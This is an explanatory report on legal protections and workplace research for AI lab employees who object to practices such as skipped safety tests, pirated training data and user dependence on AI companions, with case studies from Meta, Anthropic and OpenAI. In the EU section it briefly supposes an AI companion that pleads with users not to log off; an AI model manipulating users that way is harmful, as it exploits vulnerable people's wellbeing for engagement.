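New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, resembles SB 53 but has no whistleblower protections in any of its ten sections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the original protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, and that the March amendment removed this protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the removal in an earlier amendment.

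New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022) protects an employee who reports a practice that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A dangerous practice can qualify even if it is legal and the harm would not be catastrophic. The law also covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects people who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it. Courts can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful violations, punitive damages.

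A researcher in a New York office could therefore argue that the companion endangers public health. She would have to persuade a court that dependence is a health danger and that her evidence was specific enough, perhaps by showing that heavy users were sleeping less or talking more about self-harm. A claim based only on a general belief that artificial friendship is bad for society would probably fail. If the court decided that her case had no basis in law or fact, it could order her to pay the company's legal fees.

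She would normally have to alert a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. She could skip this step if the practice might endanger a minor's welfare, or if she reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew and would do nothing. Both exceptions could matter for an AI companion popular with teenagers. Unlike California, New York does not require an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

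Illinois has both kinds of law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* follows California's closely, with the same two grounds for reporting and the same anonymous channel for large developers. It omits California's provisions on the burden of proof, legal fees and court orders. The duty to comply with a published framework begins in 2028, so skipping a test before then may not breach the Illinois act.

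The AI act gives individuals no new right to sue. But the Illinois General Assembly also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does let employees sue, to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith. The amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might cover a disclosure to a newspaper, although courts may read it more narrowly. Like New York's law, the Whistleblower Act already protected good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not the practice was legal. That older provision is more useful for concern C than anything in the AI act.

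### Securities law and the employee who tells only her boss

Federal securities laws protect people who report that a company has deceived investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies mainly to publicly traded companies, which include Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has more generous remedies, including double back pay and the right to go straight to federal court.

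Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, reported possible securities violations to senior management and lost his job. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had not reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or filed the administrative complaint that Sarbanes-Oxley requires within 180 days of a dismissal. He sued under Dodd-Frank.

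In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, explains that Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC, and Somers didn't qualify because he had told only his employer. If he had also told the SEC, he could have sued even if the company had punished him only for the internal report.

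The ruling can leave employees less protected when they raise concerns the way AI companies ask them to. OpenAI, for instance, wants employees to raise most safety concerns first in ordinary conversations at work. If an employee follows that advice when she believes the company has misled investors, she gets only the weaker of the two federal protections until she also contacts the SEC. New York's general law, by contrast, usually requires her to alert the company before she goes to a public body. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first therefore seems sensible, because the order in which a person makes her reports can decide whether she has a case.

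Vanatko notes that about 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had first reported internally. Neither that figure nor AIWI's figure on retaliation measures how likely a person who reports internally is to suffer for it. The awards leave out people who told only their employer, because everyone who wins one has gone to the SEC. An employer also can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about.

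Securities law can cover any of the three concerns, but only if the lab deceived investors. Concern A might qualify if the lab told shareholders that it had run every test in its framework. For concern C, the researcher would need a false or misleading statement, such as a claim to investors that research showed the companion was good for users' mental health. Without such a statement, she would have little to report under securities law, even if the product was harmful.

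### Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data. It covers contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. They may report internally or directly to a public authority, but may go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. An employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach must prove that it had other reasons.

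Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to breaches of that act. This helps most with concerns A and B. Companies that provide the most capable models must evaluate them for systemic risks, so leaving out a test may breach the AI Act. The act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. An engineer in Paris who finds pirated books can therefore report that the policy is missing or that the company ignores it, even though copyright is not one of the directive's listed fields.

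Concern C is again harder. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion that pleads with users not to log off might break the first rule, and a researcher with reasonable grounds to think so should be protected. If the companion is merely so pleasant that some people cannot give it up, it probably breaks neither rule.

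British law, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London, gives an objecting employee more protection. It covers workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is in danger. The danger can be to a single person and need not be unlawful.

### The federal AI whistleblower bill

A bill in Congress would extend similar protection across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to *S. 1792* by the bill tracker Legisletter. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that wrote to the committee's chairman in support, including the National Whistleblower Center.

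The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. People could take these reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If a company retaliated against them, they could get their jobs back with double back pay.

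The bill has no 50-death threshold and does not limit protection to staff who handle critical incidents. Concern B would qualify as an alleged violation of federal law. Concern C might qualify as a danger to public health, given the same sort of evidence that New York's law requires. For a researcher in San Francisco, the bill would be a much larger change than SB 53 was.

### Is lawful harm the least protected?

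| Law | A: skipped safety test | B: pirated training data | C: dependence on a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, covered employees only | Yes, if the legally required framework includes the test | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, as a breach of SB 53 | Yes | No, unless a specific legal duty applies |
| New York's general law | Yes, if the lapse is dangerous or unlawful | Yes | Perhaps, as a danger to public health |
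| Illinois's general law | Yes, if the lapse is dangerous or unlawful | Yes | Perhaps, as a danger to public health |
| Federal securities law | Only with deception of investors | Only with deception of investors | Only with deception of investors |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Yes, for evaluations the AI Act requires | Probably, through the copyright policy | Only if the feature may breach EU law |
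| Federal AI bill, not enacted | Probably | Yes | Perhaps, as a danger to public health |

The table mostly supports the view that objections to lawful harm outside the catastrophic category have the weakest protection, since it has no plain "yes" for Concern C. But the view needs two corrections.

Some people who warn of catastrophe are unprotected, much like the researcher with concern C. If a California product designer discovers a catastrophic danger, SB 53 doesn't protect her because she isn't a covered employee. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect her either if nobody has broken a law.

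The law gives the least protection to objections about consent, fairness or complicity, where the conduct is legal and the objector cannot point to a specific danger to the public. Suppose a court rules that a lab may train on books it has bought, and an engineer still thinks the company should have asked the writers for permission. She has no violation or danger to anyone's health to report, so even New York's law would not protect her. The same is true of many objections to lawful surveillance or weapons contracts. Federal labour law may protect employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it usually offers little protection to someone objecting on behalf of customers or strangers.

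If the law protected every ethical disagreement, a company could find it hard to reassign an employee who refused to work on a product she disliked, and courts would have to judge whether the product was a good idea. That is a fair reason not to protect all objections, but it does little to justify where California draws the line. New York and Illinois already have courts decide whether an employee had honest or reasonable grounds to fear a substantial and specific danger, and California could do the same.

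### Contracts that restrict speech

An employee may be willing to risk her job and speak publicly even where no statute protects the disclosure. A contract can make speaking out expensive, especially after she leaves.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, declined to sign and said this equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from their promises not to criticise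 it, except where those promises were mutual.

In a July 2024 complaint to the SEC, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements, or any other means, to impede people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites AI companies' alleged use of such agreements as a reason for the federal bill, arguing that the agreements discourage current and former staff from going to the government.

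Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing them from its standard agreements. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. It is unclear whether this protects a former employee who criticizes the company over copyright or military sales, because that depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "safety". Anthropic has more recently told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain no terms that could deter people from disclosing risks, which is more reassuring.

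California law now limits these contracts too, though mostly for people who already have statutory protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or from reporting illegal conduct as section 1102.5 allows. It does not protect a former employee who wants to tell a newspaper about a lawful product.

Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, shows that a contract can still restrict a former employee's public criticism. Her 2017 severance agreement included a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses the company's leaders of misconduct and of indifference to the harm their products caused. Meta, which disputes her account, took her to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides in place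 of a court. Within days, the arbitrator issued an emergency order requiring her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging statements, but did not rule on whether her claims were true.

The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The following month she testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China and its treatment of teenage users. The order still barred her from making the same case in interviews about the book.

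## What does research on speaking up at work predict?

Before any law or contract applies, an employee has to decide whether to raise her concern, whom to tell and how to describe it. Management researchers have studied these decisions for decades, mostly in ordinary companies. Their work suggests that staff will describe an objection in terms of what their managers already care about, which at a frontier lab includes "safety". It also suggests that many people will keep quiet, often because they expect nothing to change.

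### How employees sell an issue

Researchers use the term "issue selling" for employees' efforts to get senior managers to notice and act on an issue. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, two American management scholars, laid out the theory in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). They argued that executives can look into only a few of the matters that reach them, and that a matter becomes important to a company only when someone with power believes it affects the company's performance. Employees therefore compete for executives' attention, and they risk some of their own credibility when they do.

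An employee first judges whether to speak up at all. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what made a setting favourable or unfavourable for raising an issue. The good signs they named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Fear of negative consequences was a bad sign.

If she goes ahead, she has to decide how to present the issue. She can call it a threat or an opportunity, support it with figures, or bundle it with a goal that managers already have. The researcher with concern C, for example, could describe the harm to the companion's lonely users, warn of lawsuits, or attach the problem to the lab's existing work on sycophancy.

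She then chooses whom to involve. If she acts alone, she can move quickly and spare her manager embarrassment by keeping the matter private. Colleagues who join her share the risk and make it harder to dismiss the concern as one person's opinion, but executives may resent what looks like a campaign. She also has to choose between a formal proposal and a quiet conversation.

Her timing also matters, because engineers can easily change the companion while they are still designing it, but acting on the same evidence a week before launch would mean a delay. Waiting sometimes helps, though, because a lawsuit or a critical news story can make executives care about something they ignored the month before.

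In 2001 Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues examined managers' accounts of 82 attempts at issue selling, or trying to draw leaders' attention to an issue. The managers said it mattered how they presented the issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. They also relied on knowledge that a new employee may lack, such as who had influence, which ways of raising a matter colleagues found acceptable, and what the leaders were trying to achieve. But the study recorded what managers believed had worked, and people may credit their own tactics for decisions that executives would have made anyway.

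Sellers can also improve with practice. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* is a six-year study of staff at a high-technology manufacturer who wanted to bring environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group gradually built up assets it could use and changed its tactics as it learned from experience. Its moves worked by appealing to how the people it had to persuade already thought. A lab's permanent safety team can build up the same advantages, but an engineer who finds pirated books in the training data (concern B) may raise an issue like that only once in her career, so she may not get the practice.

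### Economic and moral arguments

*Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) tested whether people change their reasons when they argue for a social cause at work. *From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) describes the experiment. MBA students chose an issue that mattered to them and explained privately why they cared about it. Half then read about a company that embraced corporate social responsibility, and half about a company that shunned it. Finally, the students wrote memos urging a boss, peer or subordinate at the company to care about the issue.

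The memos contained more economic reasons than the private statements did, and fewer reasons based on values such as fairness. The gap was wider when students wrote to a boss or to the company that shunned social responsibility. *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society*, a summary from Rice Business, where Sonenshein now teaches, gives the example of a human resources manager who wants a more diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. When she speaks to her superiors, she probably tells them that diversity will bring in more customers.

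Sonenshein measured what the students wrote, and no real manager had to act on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the economic version persuades anyone. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, including Sonenshein, 2019) examined that question and found that moral language was more influential.

*Fostering social change at work takes more than money*, from the University of Michigan, describes a series of surveys and an experiment on issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty. Mayer (2016) presented results from five studies before publication. The researchers asked employees which arguments they had used and managers how effective the appeal had been. Economic arguments made no difference, but moral arguments sometimes helped, especially when the employee tied them to the organisation's mission or values. The effectiveness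 axis on Mayer's chart of the results runs only from 5 to 6, which makes the differences look larger than they are.

The researchers think this combination works because managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing. Employees who present a moral concern as a business case may therefore weaken it.

This is better evidence than Sonenshein's about what works. In the surveys, employees may have saved their moral arguments for managers who already agreed with them, but the experiment should guard against that. I am more cautious about applying the result to AI labs, because asking a company to help curb poverty doesn't accuse anyone there of causing it.

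 Concern C says that the manager's own product hurts people, and guilt could make that manager defensive.

### Will staff call their objections "safety"?

Sonenshein advises employees to listen closely to what their company says about its values, internally and publicly, and to echo those values, according to Rice Business. At a lab that says its purpose is safety, the obvious word to echo is "safety". Anthropic, for example, calls itself an AI safety and research company. A researcher there who described users' dependence as a safety problem would be making a moral argument that fits the mission, the kind Mayer and colleagues found most effective. She would also be adapting her reasons to her audience, as Sonenshein's students did. Both studies therefore predict that staff will recast other objections as safety concerns.

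Whether staff recast an objection as a safety concern is likely to depend on the objection, the lab and their seniority. Concern C is easy to recast because dependence resembles the "harmful manipulation" in several safety frameworks. Concern B is harder because a safety team would have nothing to test, so the engineer would more likely talk about lawsuits and damages. Staff are also likely to use the word "safety" more at OpenAI, where it can bring a review by Compliance, than at xAI, where they would do better to find a law that applies. Junior staff are likely to recast objections more than senior staff, because people with more power at work say more of what they think.

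*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence from the AI industry. It draws on interviews with people responsible for ethics at technology companies. Kate (a pseudonym), a doctoral student who had held such roles at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" because she considered the words loaded. She told product teams that she was there to help them "make a better product". Her account supports the general prediction that people borrow the language of whoever decides, but it isn't evidence that they will choose the word "safety".

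Recasting an objection can lead a company to fix the wrong problem. Suppose the researcher with concern C presents dependence as a case of sycophancy. The safety team tests the companion, trains it to flatter users less and closes the matter, but lonely people keep depending on it. If she objected to the dependence itself, her concern remains unresolved. Conner reports that Sonenshein acknowledges two other drawbacks: companies may not recognise the true reasons for what they do, and employees may feel anxious about saying one thing and believing another.

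To test the prediction, a researcher could compare what employees write to their managers with the reasons they give in private. If the two matched, the prediction would be wrong, even if both often included the word "safety". Someone who sincerely regards dependence as a safety problem is not recasting the objection, and the labs use the word so broadly that many employees may think this way. The prediction would also be weakened if most internal objections to data collection or military sales were explicitly about consent or complicity, or if staff used "safety" just as often at labs where doing so didn't help them. Open letters and resignation statements are weaker evidence either way because they are also written for the public.

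### Why people say nothing

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it could credibly leave. But the people who care most about quality may also be the first to leave, depriving the organisation of its best critics.

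AI researchers have scarce skills and can usually find another job, so by this reasoning executives should take their complaints seriously. But shares in a fast-growing company make leaving more expensive. And once a lab's most worried staff have left, its executives will hear fewer objections and could easily mistake that for agreement.

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why everyone in an organisation can know about a problem without anyone telling management. They put much of the blame on managers who fear negative feedback and assume they know best. Such managers tend to keep decisions to themselves and offer few ways to disagree, and employees come to believe that speaking up is both dangerous and pointless. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but its distinction between danger and futility is useful.

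An anonymous hotline makes speaking up less dangerous but does little about its futility. For instance, OpenAI's review of concern C could be perfectly safe to use, and staff would still ignore it if they thought it always found that the right people had already decided.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), looked at beliefs that people bring with them to work. In four studies, beginning with interviews at a large multinational company, they identified five unspoken rules:

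- Don't criticise something the boss helped to create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. They may have learned these beliefs from parents, teachers or earlier employers, so even an open-minded manager may not hear what the team thinks.

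Several of the rules conflict with what labs ask of their staff. OpenAI prefers people to raise safety concerns in settings such as launch meetings, where an objection is most likely to embarrass the boss. Going to Compliance instead means bypassing the boss. The rule about solid data is hardest to meet for concern C, because dependence takes months to appear and the researcher may need her manager's permission to study it. An employee who finds that the lab skipped a required safety test (concern A) can point to the gap in the records.

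### Does the type of wrongdoing matter?

For *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, Near and colleagues (2004) surveyed employees of a large military base. Employees who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report what they saw than those who had seen stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination.

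Reporting rates didn't track whether the conduct was illegal. People reported mismanagement, which often breaks no law, more than stealing, which is illegal. Safety problems were also in the less reported group, so we should be wary of assuming that people find safety easy to talk about. However, the finding comes from a single employer, and safety on a military base differs from safety at an AI lab.

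The main reason people gave for not reporting something, no matter what they had seen, was that they thought nothing could be done. This supports Morrison and Milliken's point about futility and suggests that labs should worry at least as much about showing that reports lead to results as about protecting the identities of the people who make them.

The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Near and colleagues found that the type of wrongdoing was related to how comprehensive the retaliation was, the cost of the wrongdoing and the quality of the evidence. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (Somers and Casal, 2011), a study of management accountants and financial fraud, also found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether people reported it, but found no relationship between type and retaliation. This may be because different kinds of financial fraud resemble each other more than theft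 resembles sexual harassment. Neither study provides much support for the idea that people who object to a lawful product suffer more retaliation than people who report a crime.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly samples public lists of notable whistleblowers in a range of industries. Over 90% were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. The whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, external bodies over time. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of between 43% and 57% of them, and four of the 30 received death threats.

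Only 13% reported anonymously, but people who stay anonymous rarely become notable, so this figure is weak evidence that anonymous channels matter less than the labs' policies imply. The sample also leaves out everyone who raised a problem quietly and got it fixed, so the figures on harm are a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary employee who talks to her manager.

### What AI workers report

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of them worked on responsible AI, the industry's name for efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. Eleven did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

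Most participants described their organisations as reactive. Disastrous press coverage usually prompted them to act, and many participants said that colleagues could treat responsible AI as a "taboo topic". Some got attention in meetings by asking, "What if ProPublica found out", referring to an American investigative newsroom. They appealed to reputation much as Sonenshein's students appealed to profit.

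Speaking up sometimes worked. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model due for release, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. But some of these volunteers had risked their careers. A few participants described problems with stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. This resembles the pattern Hirschman described, although the researchers don't say why those people left.

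Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics. Most of these workers found their colleagues friendly and their leaders unhelpful. Product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. A former employee of a large technology company said that no vice president would speak up for a team that got in the way of somebody's launch.

The ethics workers also struggled to produce the numbers their companies wanted. When one of them recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. An intern called James had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by ignoring harm on its platform than by slowing the platform down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising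 its teams. Such changes broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on.

A safety framework gives staff some of what these people lacked. An employee with concern A can point to a commitment the company has already made, although the pressure to launch remains. The researcher with concern C is closer to Kate's position and has to persuade a product manager.

Without such a commitment, the risk falls on individuals. A man called Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to have to act as the whistleblower, without any protection, if a problem surfaced around a launch. Participants also said that people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work, faced more of this pressure.

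*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) looks beyond specialists. The researchers surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents, including some at non-profits and firms outside the technology industry. The engineers' concerns included military uses, privacy and surveillance. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers conclude that engineers need more power, including collective power, to resolve ethical problems, as well as help spotting them.

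*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) puts more weight on awareness. Its 40 interviewees had some authority to intervene in their systems on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. The two findings are compatible, since people can overlook some problems and be powerless over others. For concern C, awareness may well come first, because a team that measures success by the time users spend with a companion could mistake dependence for popularity.

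More recent research suggests that ethical doubts are common and that acting on them is tiring. Researchers from the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 developers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Regret can be mild, so this doesn't mean that half of developers are keeping a serious objection to themselves.

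*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that several interviewees described "ethical fatigue", the strain of repeatedly raising concerns about fairness in a workplace that values speed. It also warns that when such people are isolated, others may play down their concerns or leave them unaddressed. The environmental staff at the manufacturer became more effective over six years, but they worked as a group and built on earlier gains, whereas someone who raises every issue alone may wear out.

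Few participants in any of these studies are likely to have worked at a frontier lab. Rakova and colleagues did their interviews three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The companies in the study by Ali and colleagues had between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees. That range could include Google or Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were much smaller in 2022. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed people under the tightest restrictions.

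*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) deals directly with frontier labs, but it offers arguments rather than survey results. It argues that employees might censor themselves if outside reviewers asked them whether their lab was following its own framework, because they all gain when the company releases a model or rises in value, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. Its proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what the agreements allow.

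If that is right, staff may also hesitate to report problems inside the official safety scope. An employee who owns shares has the same financial reason to keep quiet about a skipped safety test as about a companion feature. Her reason may be stronger for the safety test, since a failed test can delay the release of a whole model.

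## What happened when staff questioned how training data was obtained?

Several AI companies have faced a real version of concern B, in which an engineer finds pirated books in the training data. The best evidence comes from Meta, because authors sued the company and the court unsealed some of its internal messages. Researchers there objected to pirated books on ethical grounds in 2022. When the question reached Meta's chief executive the next year, the company was weighing cost, competition and legal risk.

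| Company | Who objected | Who heard the objection | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Researchers and engineers | Colleagues and company lawyers | Senior managers, after the question went to Mark Zuckerberg |
| Anthropic | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Not applicable | Founders and executives |
| OpenAI | Suchir Balaji, a researcher | The press, after he had left | Unknown |
| Stability AI | Ed Newton-Rex, a vice president | Other leaders, then the public | The company's other leaders |
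| xAI | Workers whose faces the company wanted to record | Project managers | Management |

### Meta's pirated books

Meta wanted books because they are long, consistent and usually well written, which helps a language model handle long passages. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, says that the company first tried to license them and that its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors usually held the necessary rights, some publishers ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price.

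In October 2022 Meta downloaded the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen) to find out whether its books were worth using to train the company's Llama models. If they were, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones. That month Melanie Kambadur, who worked on AI at Meta, refused to take part in this kind of data collection, Mora reports in *New Meta Emails Reveal That the Company Downloaded 81.7 TB*. Another researcher wrote in the unsealed messages that pirated material should be "beyond our ethical threshold".

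Meta changed its plan in spring 2023. After failing to get licences, it escalated the question to Mark Zuckerberg and decided to train on the LibGen copies themselves. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books it could have licensed from certain publishers, and gave up on licensing.

An internal Meta memo described LibGen as "a dataset we know to be pirated" and recorded that it had been approved for Llama 3 after the escalation to Zuckerberg. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for the authors, quoted the memo in a letter to the judge in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta blacked out the memo's "Legal Risk" section.

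Other filings suggest what the managers were weighing. In the newsletter *Departing from history to share a very personal story*, the author Farrell quotes staff who called LibGen "essential" for matching the best models and warned that using it could weaken Meta's position with regulators. An email proposed "mitigations", such as removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had used LibGen. These steps might have reduced Meta's legal exposure but would not have helped the writers.

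The engineers doing the downloading had a narrower worry about Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it. In April 2023 Nikolay Bashlykov, a research engineer, wrote that torrenting from a corporate laptop "doesn't feel right", followed by a smiley. By September he was raising the issue seriously. He told Meta's legal team that torrenting would mean sharing the files with outsiders, which "could be legally not OK", according to *Meta emails reveal torrenting of pirated books for AI training*, a repost of an Ars Technica report.

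In early 2024 Meta nevertheless torrented Anna's Archive, a larger collection that includes LibGen. An engineer wrote a script to prevent uploading after a download had finished, but apparently not during the download. It is unclear whether the script was a response to Bashlykov's warning.

It is also unclear whether the researchers' objections had anything to do with the escalation to Zuckerberg. Chhabria connects the escalation with the failed licensing talks, so it looks more like an ordinary business approval than the handling of a complaint. There is no public evidence that Meta punished Kambadur. She still worked there in 2025, when she gave the court a statement supporting the company on a factual point.

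### The ruling on Meta

Meta argued that its training was fair use. In June 2025 Chhabria agreed that training was highly "transformative", meaning that Meta had used the books for a very different purpose from reading. Experts who tried to make Llama repeat its training data could get no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on training only because of the evidence before him. He thought training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since AI models could flood the market with competing books, but the thirteen authors had barely made that argument and offered no evidence for it. He stressed that his decision did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general.

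Chhabria found that Meta's knowledge of the piracy would not change the result. He wrote that the law was unsettled on whether bad faith matters to fair use, and he doubted that it should. EFF, a digital rights group, had likewise argued that the legality of training should not depend on how a company obtained the books. That is a reasonable reading of copyright law, which is mainly concerned with whether copying harms the market for the original. But a researcher who thinks it wrong to use stolen books gets little help from a legal analysis of the training.

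The court has not yet decided whether Meta unlawfully distributed books while torrenting. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites an estimate by Meta's own expert that other users could have received about 30% of the downloaded data, or more than 40 terabytes. Meta replied that this would not prove it had uploaded books by the authors suing it.

In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to other people's infringement, an issue Bashlykov had warned the legal team about in September 2023. In the court's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*, Chhabria called the request "quite difficult" to decide. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists 11 December 2026 as the due date for the authors' main brief and 25 February 2027 as the hearing date.

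### Anthropic's two libraries

Anthropic also used pirated books, but there is no public record of an internal objection. The company downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*. Co-founder Ben Mann downloaded copies from two of the pirated collections in 2021.

In the same court's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic then became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. The company spent many millions of dollars on printed copies, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

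Some employees may well have objected in private. A junior engineer who disliked the pirate library would have had to criticise something a founder had helped create, which Detert and Edmondson found people are reluctant to do. But the reason we know about is legal, and it was enough to change how Anthropic obtained books.

In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not (Sookman, *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, 2025). He ordered a trial on damages, including whether the infringement was wilful (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025).

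Anthropic settled before that trial for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. It was the largest copyright settlement in American history, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025). The court gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025. Because there was no trial, Anthropic's staff never had to testify in open court about what they knew and whether anyone had complained.

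Buying the books ended the piracy, but no one asked the writers for permission. A writer gets nothing when a second-hand copy is sold and has no say in what the buyer does with it.

### Suchir Balaji's argument against OpenAI

Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years as a researcher at OpenAI, where he helped gather and organise the internet data behind ChatGPT. He assumed at the time that the company could use anything on the internet, according to eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher* (2024), a summary of his New York Times interview. He later changed his mind, left in August 2024, and in October told the newspaper that OpenAI had broken copyright law.

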